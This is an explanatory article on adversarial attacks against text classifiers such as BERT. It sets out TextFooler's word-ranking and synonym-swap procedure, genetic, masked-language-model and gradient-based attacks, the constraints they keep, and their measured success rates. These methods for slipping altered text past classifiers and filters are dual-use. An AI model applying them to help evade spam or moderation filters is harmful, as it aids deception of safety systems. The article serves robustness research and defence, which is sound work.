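# Generating adversarial text against language models: automated attacks and human-written examples

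## What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input made or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. The input can be an image, audio, code or text. For text, the model is most often a classifier, which might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or an email "spam" or "not spam". The attacker looks for wording that changes the model's answer without changing the correct answer. The model under attack is called the target model, and the change to the original input is called the perturbation.

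Spammers were using adversarial text before the term existed. By 2004 they were padding their messages with innocuous words to get past filters that had learned which words are typical of spam. Research grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks fail on pictures altered in ways people can't see.

### Invisible in a picture, visible in a sentence

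The standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon after a small change to the pixels. The change is too small for an ordinary image file to store. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can have a large effect. Its method moves every pixel value up or down by at most a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes shift the model's internal sum by εmn. With enough pixels, the shift becomes large even though no pixel value has moved by more than ε.

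Words can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts the way pixels can. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, each of which can shift by 1/255 of its range, while a line from a film review may have twenty words, each either the original word or a different one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from the observation that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) exploits an exception in how computers store text, using invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets to make strings that look the same on screen but reach the model as different data. Other changes are visible to varying degrees, and according to *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023),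 experts disagree about how much scrambling of letters a reader notices.

Text also differs from images in that a small change can alter the correct label. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after every pixel is changed slightly, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its correct label. A definition for text therefore has to state what must stay the same, and researchers have specified this in many ways.

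### The definition and its four constraints

Write F for the target model, x for the original text and x_adv for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask for two things:

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε

The first condition is that the model's answer changes. In the second, the function Sim scores how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. (In the image case, ε is instead the largest change allowed.) Attacks normally start only from texts that the model classifies correctly, because changing a wrong answer might correct it.

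Sim is usually computed by another program. Jin and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists as the score. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes the practical reason for this, which is that asking people to judge every candidate is slow and expensive. But a computed score only approximates human judgement. Two sentences that differ by one word are similar by most measures, even though that word may determine the correct answer.

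Morris and colleagues generalize the definition. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true when the attack has achieved its aim, and the altered text must satisfy a list of true-or-false constraints, C₁ to Cₙ. The aim can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). Against a translation system, it might be a translation in which every word has changed. The condition on Sim is then one possible constraint. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on text into four kinds, building on the categories of attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), and illustrate each with a spoiled version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

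| Constraint | What the altered text must keep | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning of the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | Correct grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the original characters | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The look of a text that nobody has touched | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

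The "gonna" version keeps the meaning of the line, but a reader who knows that Shakespeare wrote it will suspect tampering, because the word first appears in print two centuries after him. Overlap is the easiest constraint to compute. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. It is relevant mainly to attacks that allow misspellings.

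Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper has to keep the grammar intact, whereas readers of an illegally copied document may know it has been altered and not care. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework can stand out in an academic paper. Even the semantics constraint does not always achieve its purpose of preserving the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

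Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an altered text valid if readers still give it the original label, and natural if they think a person wrote it and nobody altered it. Validity matters because a hateful message that readers no longer find hateful may pass a filter, but that doesn't help its author. Only readers can judge whether a text is valid and natural, and when 378 of them examined the output of nine attacks, it often fell short on both.

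### Kinds of change and levels of access

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) classifies text perturbations by the size of the unit they change. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, as in "terrib1e" for "terrible". Word-level attacks mostly replace words with near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks add a sentence or rephrase an existing one.

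TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of an open-source library of attacks, instead distinguishes attacks by how the new text resembles the original. Some attacks aim for a text that looks almost the same, for example by adding typos, and a spellchecker can undo much of their effect. Others aim for a text that means the same. A word-level change can be very slight. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing only "film" with "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the classifier's prediction.

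All of these are edits to an existing text. People can also write adversarial examples from scratch. There is then no original text x, so the similarity condition doesn't apply, and the example's validity depends on whether other readers agree with the writer about the right answer.

How an attacker searches depends on how much access they have to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly and in which direction each part of the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include confidence scores, the attack is called score-based, or "soft-label" in many papers. The attacker can then delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the model's confidence changes, which is the word's saliency. For a twenty-word sentence, this takes about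 twenty runs of the model before the attacker replaces any words.

In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) considers this the realistic case, because most commercial services return no confidence scores. Deleting one word usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker learns little from it. Many hard-label attacks therefore replace words at random until the label changes, then restore as much of the original text as they can while keeping the label wrong. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes effort on texts far from the original. Its attack starts from the original text, looks for a small group of words that keep the label the same even when the words around them change, and replaces that group.

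### Tasks, models and measures

Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. The usual test sets are MR (single sentences about films, averaging 20 words), Yelp (customer reviews of about 150 words) and IMDB (film reviews of about 215 words). In natural language inference, or NLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, given "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", the sentence "A man is making music" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" does neither. The SNLI collection contains 570,000 such pairs drawn from image captions, and MultiNLI adds transcribed speech, fiction and government reports. Both tasks have a short, fixed list of answers, which makes it easy to tell when the model's answer has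 changed.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a neural network that learned general patterns of language by predicting hidden words from the words on either side. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means they train it further on labelled examples of one task. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has the same design but gets better results, mainly because it was trained longer on more text. Most experiments from before 2025 attack fine-tuned models of this generation. The definitions also apply to large language models, since one can prompt them to choose a label.

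Four numbers describe how an attack fares:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked texts on which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
- **After-attack accuracy** is the share of all test texts, including those the model had wrong from the start, on which the model is still right when the attack is over.
- **Share of words changed** is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text.
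- **Queries** are runs of the target model on candidate texts. They cost money, and a flood of near-identical inputs may also give the attacker away.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly. An attacker targets only those 90 and flips the model's answer on 72, so the success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The model is still right on 18 of the 100 reviews, so after-attack accuracy is 18%. Now suppose readers look at the 72 altered reviews and keep the original label on only half of them. The other 36 are not adversarial examples, because their original label is no longer correct. Valid success is therefore 36/90, or 40%. Guo and colleagues report a related figure, the consistency rate, which divides by the number of successful flips rather than the number of attempts. With readers as judges it would be 50% here, though Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge.

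TextAttack describes a character-level attack on 200 film reviews, 43 of which the model had already misclassified. The attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and reduced the model's accuracy on all 200 reviews to 14.5%. It changed 15.5% of the words on average, about three in a typical review, and needed 32.7 queries per success.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. When Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, a score-based attack that swaps in synonyms, against BERT on the MR reviews, it succeeded 14% of the time with a limit of 50 queries, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150. Looser constraints also raise the success rate. It is safest to compare models within a single experiment. With 100 queries per text on MR, Liang and colleagues reached success rates of 47.5% against BERT, 44.1% against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language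 model, used with only a prompt, and 32.1% against the same model after fine-tuning.

### What people make adversarial text for

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) name four uses for adversarial text: security, evaluation, explanation and extra training data. They complain that most research mixes these up, which matters because each use needs different constraints.

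Robustness tests measure how well a model's accuracy on ordinary text holds up when the wording changes. The altered texts have to be valid, or the test will count reasonable answers as errors. The same texts can also show what a model relies on. If changing "film" to "films" in a review changes the model's output, something other than the reviewer's opinion is determining that output.

Researchers can also train models on adversarial examples to make the models harder to attack. This worked well early on with images, when Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit-recognition network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It has worked less reliably with text. Jin and colleagues reported that it helped, but Morris and colleagues added machine-made adversarial reviews to BERT's training data and found the resulting models about as easy to attack as before.

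The remaining use is getting past a filter, as spammers do, and researchers disagree about what makes a good example for this purpose. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that misspellings and broken syntax are of little use against a real system, because people and grammar checkers spot them easily, and accepts them only as training material. Chen and colleagues start from what real attackers want and find that simple rule-based edits serve those aims better than more elaborate methods. The right standard depends largely on the message, since fake news has to look like the work of an honest writer, while an advertisement for pills only has to get through the filter and be readable.

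## TextFooler: replacing the words a classifier relies on

TextFooler is a score-based attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the target model's answer changes. Jin and colleagues released it in 2019, and researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026. One of Jin and colleagues' examples uses a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a sentiment classifier's label for the line from negative to positive.

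The attack first ranks the words of the text by their influence on the model, then works down the ranking looking for replacements.

### Ranking the words

Write Y for the correct label of a text x, and F_Y(x) for the model's confidence in that label. The attack measures saliency by deletion, running the model on x∖wᵢ, the text without the word wᵢ, for each word in turn. If the model still answers Y, the word's importance score is the drop in confidence:

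I(wᵢ) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x∖wᵢ)

If the deletion changes the answer to some other label Z, the score also includes the confidence that Z has gained:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(x) − F_Y(x∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(x∖wᵢ) − F_Z(x)]

With only two labels, Z gains exactly what Y loses, so the extra term doubles the score. The gain and the loss can differ when there are three labels, as in NLI. Either way, the extra term moves a word up the ranking if removing it changes the predicted label.

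The attack then excludes stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The stop-word list also contains "not", "no", "never" and "without", so the attack does not replace negations.

### Finding a replacement

TextFooler uses word embeddings to find near-synonyms. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, which have a high cosine similarity. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Making such a swap in a restaurant review could change the correct label as well as the model's answer.

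Jin and colleagues therefore took their embeddings from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, who had adjusted existing ones using 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. If d is the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus their cosine, the adjustment minimizes the sum of three costs:

- For each pair of antonyms, the cost is the amount by which d falls short of 1.
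- For each pair of synonyms, the cost is d itself.
- For words that were close neighbours at the start, the cost is any increase in d, which preserves most of what the original embeddings had captured.

Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The method still placed some pairs, such as "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast", much closer together than human raters did.

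TextFooler takes the word at the top of its ranking and collects up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It discards those with a different part of speech, which would remove "afford" as a substitute for "expensive". It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to score how similar the result is to the original. Only candidates that score high enough go to the target model.

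If any candidate changes the model's answer, the attack keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

The code that Jin and colleagues released doesn't quite match this description. The developers of TextAttack, who reimplemented the attack, concluded that the code accepts neighbours with a cosine as low as 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the two words rather than about 46. TextAttack's version also allows swaps between nouns and verbs, and skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words. Both versions compare each new sentence with the partly altered text from the previous step, not with the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

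### A worked example

Take the review "A dull script wastes a talented cast", and suppose that the model calls it negative with a confidence of 0.94. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word in turn gives the following ranking:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.38 (answer becomes "positive") | 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12 |
| dull | 0.61 | 0.33 |
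| script | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| talented | 0.97 | −0.03 |

The attack skips both stop words and begins with "wastes". Suppose three candidates pass the filters, and "squanders" lowers the confidence to 0.66, "misuses" to 0.72 and "dissipates" to 0.81. The model still predicts "negative" each time, so the attack keeps "squanders", which lowers the confidence most, and goes on to "dull".

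Four candidates pass this time. The confidence is 0.70 with "boring", 0.58 with "lacklustre", 0.41 with "drab" and 0.29 with "muted", and the last two change the classifier's answer. "Muted" has the larger effect, but the sentence with "drab" is closer to the original (a similarity of 0.93 against 0.88), so the attack uses "A drab script squanders a talented cast", which a reader would still call negative.

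The attack has used one query on the original sentence, seven on the deletions, three on "wastes" and four on "dull", for a total of 15. The filters use no queries because they run on the attacker's own computer. Real attacks usually have more candidates to try. On MR's 20-word reviews, Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries on average against BERT, and only about 21 of those would have been used for the original text and the ranking.

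### Synonyms with the wrong sense

These embeddings give each word a single list of numbers, however many meanings it has. The neighbours of "show" therefore include words that fit only some of its uses. Jin and colleagues report that "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Morris and colleagues found that the phrase "surprisingly romantic ride", describing a film, became "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

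The sentence check catches some of these errors. Without it, "very expressive" faces became "very diction"; with it, they became "very affective", which uses an adjective like the original. In another example, "melrose place" became "melrose mise" without the check and "melrose spot" with it. Jin and colleagues present this as an improvement, but "Melrose Place" is the name of a television series, so no synonym would have worked.

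In NLI, even a reasonable substitute can change the correct answer. "A kid in a red hat is running" implies "a kid is running", but not "a girl is running". *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a test on the related task of deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. Three crowd workers labelled each of 200 TextFooler examples, and their majority label matched the original only 71.5% of the time. The mismatches came mostly from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

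### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each test set. On AG's News, the classifier labels the topic of a news item, and on the fake-news set it labels whether an article is genuine. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of writing as the training data ("matched") and one with other kinds ("mismatched"). For NLI, the attack changed only the second sentence of each pair, and the lengths below are for that sentence.

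| Test set | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
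| MultiNLI, mismatched | 12 | 82.1% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 86 |

The attack succeeded on about 87% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and on about 96% of the SNLI pairs. It changed three or four words in a typical MR review, about 13 in an IMDB review, and one or two in an SNLI sentence. The number of queries grew roughly with text length, at five to eight per word. BERT was hardest to fool on fake news, where Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model classify a real article as fake but much harder to make it classify a fake article as real.

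Older networks did worse on reviews and news. A convolutional network that scored 89.2% on IMDB fell to 0.0% after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. Jin and colleagues concluded that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. SNLI is an exception, since BERT began with the highest accuracy of the three models tested there but ended below one of the others.

The TextFooler paper also tests how much the ranking contributed by changing the same share of words, chosen at random. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% when the words were chosen by ranking, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%. So BERT's answers depended heavily on a few words in each text, and deleting words one at a time was a good way to find them.

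### How much the search matters

TextFooler's search is greedy, taking the best option at each step and never going back. It needs a shortcut like this because a text of W words with T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, which is about 10³⁴ for 20 words with 50 replacements for each.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared several searches while holding the replacements and constraints fixed. Their constraints were stricter than TextFooler's, so the success rates are lower. These are the results against BERT on Yelp, using the same kind of embeddings:

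| Search | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by deletion (TextFooler) | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy, reconsidering every word at each step | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, keeping the eight best texts | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Ranking the words once keeps the number of queries proportional to W × T, whereas reconsidering every word at each step makes it grow with W² × T. Ranking therefore takes far fewer queries on long texts, but it misses some examples that slower searches find. On MR's short reviews, the full greedy search needed only 35 queries, compared with 29 for the ranked search, and succeeded more often. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when queries are tightly limited, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

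Random order did surprisingly well here, given how badly it did for Jin and colleagues. This is probably because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the random version could change, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text. Ranking matters less when an attacker is willing to change many words. The gap between ranked and random order also varies with the source of synonyms. When Yoo and colleagues drew them from HowNet, a database of word meanings, attacks that ranked the words succeeded 91.9% of the time on Yelp, compared with 72.3% for random order.

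These comparisons also cast doubt on the original claim that TextFooler outperformed an earlier genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on SNLI of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks had different constraints. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on MR under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, 95.0% of the time against 91.1%. TextFooler's main advantage was efficiency, since the genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

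### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't query the target freely might build examples against another model and hope they also fool the target. Jin and colleagues tested this by taking examples that had fooled one model and running them on two others. On IMDB, BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the examples made against the convolutional network, barely below its usual accuracy of 90.9%. The examples transferred better on SNLI, where BERT correctly classified 67.7% and 59.3% of those made against two older NLI models.

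They also state that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their own figures support this for only one of the four older models. Each of the remaining three was damaged at least as much by examples made against the other older model on the same task. Later tests have found little transfer too. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an independent comparison of attacks, rates TextFooler best overall but finds that its examples transfer worst. Much of what the attack exploits therefore seems specific to one trained model.

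### What the first human evaluation could show

Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. The raters scored grammar from 1 to 5, chose a label for each text, and judged whether the altered sentence was similar to the original. Two native English speakers with a university-level education did each task, after passing a trial batch.

| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
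| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (1 = similar, 0.5 = ambiguous, 0 = dissimilar) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

This was good evidence that most of the output wasn't gibberish and that many of the model's errors were real. But if 15% of the SNLI examples no longer had their original label, the valid success rate there was closer to 81% than 96%. Some of the disagreement may have been ordinary inconsistency between readings, which the study doesn't separate from actual changes of label. With only 100 sentences, sampling error alone could plausibly put the 92% for MR anywhere from 85% to 96%.

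The MR sentences also came from attacks on an older recurrent network, not on BERT, which took more changes to fool. Nobody checked the longer reviews or the news articles. Morris and colleagues object to the similarity question, since people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match. When Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether the meaning had survived, the answers were much less favourable.

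### A baseline in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use TextFooler to test defences or as a baseline for new attacks. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla language models, lists it as one of two standard baselines for word substitution, and *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses it as one of four attacks to test a detector of altered text. Convenience is probably one reason it remains in use. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) runs it through the TextAttack library and notes that the library has limited support for newer attacks.

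Results from different papers aren't always comparable. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines success rate as a share of all test texts, including those the model had already misclassified. By that measure, the original attack on BERT's classification of film reviews had a success rate of 74.5% rather than 87%.

Newer attacks beat TextFooler, though sometimes under looser constraints. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to learn which substitutions work against a particular model. The attacker cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 2.0% with 13 queries per example, compared with 4.0% and 60 queries for TextFooler. However, the 13 queries exclude those used in training, and the attack has no grammar constraint. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g".

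Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, wanted a single set of altered texts to use against 13 models that classify linked documents, such as research papers and product reviews. TextFooler's examples transferred poorly, so for their main tests they had a large language model rewrite the texts. The rewrites caused more errors, but they had instructed the model to produce text that no longer belonged to the original class, so many of these "errors" may be correct classifications of the rewritten text.

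The ranking step can also be adapted to models that don't output probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has the language model state how confident it is in its answer. The attack removes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much the stated confidence changes, and swaps in synonyms as TextFooler does.

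## TextAttack and OpenAttack: assembling attacks from common parts

TextAttack is an open-source Python library for building attacks on language models from interchangeable parts. Researchers at the University of Virginia and MIT released it in 2020. Until then, each attack had its own code, and its inventors often chose their own texts and target models for testing it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complain in *TextAttack* that re-running an older attack took a long time and often went wrong because papers left out small details. OpenAttack, a similar library from Tsinghua University, followed in 2021.

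### The four parts

In TextAttack, an attack consists of four parts:

- The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. It also scores how close each candidate text comes, which guides the search.
- The constraints are the tests that a candidate must pass.
- The transformation generates candidates, for example by replacing a word with each of its synonyms.
- The search method chooses which candidates to run on the target model and which to change further.

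In these terms, TextFooler's goal function counts any wrong label as a success. Its transformation swaps a word for a near neighbour in the adjusted embeddings, and its constraints filter those swaps. Its search is greedy and follows the deletion ranking.

Changing one part of an attack gives a new attack. For example, TextFooler can attack a translation system if its goal function is replaced with one that is true only when the new translation keeps no word of the original translation. The other three parts stay the same. In a second paper called *TextAttack*, Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) describe adapting an attack to French by replacing its English synonym dictionary with a French one.

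TextAttack calls its ready-made attacks recipes. The table shows the recipes for TextFooler and its main alternatives. All of them also leave stop words unchanged.

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest neighbours in adjusted embeddings | Word similarity, sentence similarity, part of speech | Greedy, ranked by deletion |
| Genetic attack | Nearest neighbours in adjusted embeddings | Word similarity, fit with nearby words, at most 20% of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
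| BAE | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | Sentence similarity, part of speech | Greedy, ranked by deletion |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses with the word left visible | Sentence similarity, at most 40% of words changed | Greedy, ranked by masking |
| CLARE | RoBERTa's guesses for replaced, inserted or merged words | Sentence similarity | Greedy, best edit first |
| PWWS | Synonyms from the WordNet dictionary | None | Greedy, ranked by saliency and best synonym |
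| SememePSO | Words with the same meaning labels in HowNet | None | Particle swarm |
| HotFlip | Swaps that the model's gradients favour | Word similarity, part of speech, at most two words changed | Beam search |

### The genetic search

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a search modelled on natural selection. The attack keeps a population of 60 altered texts and combines the most promising ones. It aims for a particular wrong label, such as "positive" for a negative review.

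The basic step, called Perturb, changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted embeddings, and discard any that lie beyond a fixed distance.
3. Keep the four that fit best with the surrounding words, according to a separate language model.
4. Run the target model on each of the four versions, and keep the one that gives the wanted label the highest confidence.

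The full search uses Perturb repeatedly:

1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times, to get 60 versions with one changed word each.
2. Score each version by the target model's confidence in the wanted label. If the best version already receives that label, stop.
3. Otherwise, copy the best version unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with "children". For each child, draw two parents at random, favouring those with higher scores. Take each word from one parent or the other at random, then apply Perturb to the result.
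5. Go back to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

Mixing parents lets the attack combine changes that it found separately. If one parent reads "A drab script wastes a talented cast" and the other "A dull script squanders a talented cast", their child may read "A drab script squanders a talented cast". However, a search that runs through all 20 generations needs nearly 5,000 queries, at four per use of Perturb.

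Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic attack against a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, limited to 100 words each. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews while changing 14.7% of the words. Applying Perturb greedily, with no population, succeeded on only 52%. On SNLI the genetic attack succeeded on 70%, which they attribute to the shorter sentences having fewer words to change. In one SNLI example, replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

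### Words proposed by a masked language model

To avoid synonyms with the wrong sense, three attacks from 2020 take replacement words from a masked language model. Such a model, for example BERT before fine-tuning, can fill a gap in a sentence.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, replace words as follows:

1. Rank the words by deletion, as TextFooler does.
2. Hide the top-ranked word behind a blank marker and have an ordinary copy of BERT predict the 50 likeliest words for the gap.
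3. Discard predictions with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too dissimilar to the original.
4. Run the target model on the remaining versions and choose among them by TextFooler's rule, then stop or move on to the next word.

BAE can also insert a word by putting the blank marker to the left or right of an important word and keeping that word. On MR, BAE with replacement alone cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler cut it to 30.7%. When BAE could either replace or insert at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%. TextAttack's recipe only replaces words, so it is the weaker version of BAE.

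BAE's wording is usually more natural than TextFooler's. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". But a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the word it replaces. For example, BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on the sentence-similarity score to reject such swaps, but its human evaluation gives some reason to doubt that score. Examples with both replacements and insertions scored as more similar to the originals than examples with only replacements, yet readers found them less natural and recovered the original sentiment slightly less often.

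BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) reason in *BERT-ATTACK* that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favors "cat" over "dog". Leaving the words visible also lets BERT propose candidates for every position in a single run. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these words the attack tries combinations of replacement pieces and keeps those that BERT scores as most likely.

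On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% with 1,134. When changing the second sentences of SNLI pairs, BERT-Attack used 16 queries and TextFooler used 60, but BERT-Attack left accuracy higher, at 7.4% compared with 4.0% for TextFooler.

CLARE considers three edits at every position: replacing a word, inserting one after it, or merging it with the next word, so that "New York" might become "Seattle". For each edit, RoBERTa generates words that fit the gap. CLARE discards words that are too unlikely or change the sentence too much, then picks the one that most reduces the target model's confidence in the correct label. It keeps only the best of the three edits at each position, to avoid changing the same phrase twice. Then it applies the edits one by one, starting with the most damaging, until the target model's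 answer changes or it reaches a limit.

The order matters because BAE and BERT-Attack rank positions before choosing the words to put there, whereas CLARE ranks finished edits. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports success rates on AG's News of 79.1% for CLARE, 63.4% for BERT-Attack and 56.1% for TextFooler. CLARE also changed the fewest words, 6.1% on average.

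### Dictionaries, swarms and gradients

Shuhuai Ren and colleagues published PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) in 2019. It takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. TextFooler may start with a word that strongly affects the model's score but has no useful synonym. PWWS avoids this by ranking each word on the product of two numbers: the change in the model's score when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word, and the largest change that any of its synonyms causes. A word ranks near the top only if both numbers are high. The drawback is that the attack must try every synonym of every word before it can rank the words.

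SememePSO uses HowNet, which labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) treats two words as interchangeable if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same labels as a sense of the other. This gives many more candidates than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words, including most names. The attack then searches using a particle swarm, in which each of 60 particles is an altered sentence. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version so far and from the best version found by the whole swarm. It may also change a word at random, which becomes less likely the further it has moved from the original. Early rounds favour a particle's own best version, and later rounds favour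 the swarm's.

HotFlip is the only white-box attack in the table. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each position in a text as a list with one entry per possible word, all zeros except for a 1 at the word that is there. Write J for the model's error, and x_a and x_b for the entries for the words a and b. Replacing a with b then changes the error by approximately

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

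Running the model once and computing its gradients gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. A black-box attacker would have to run the model on each swap.

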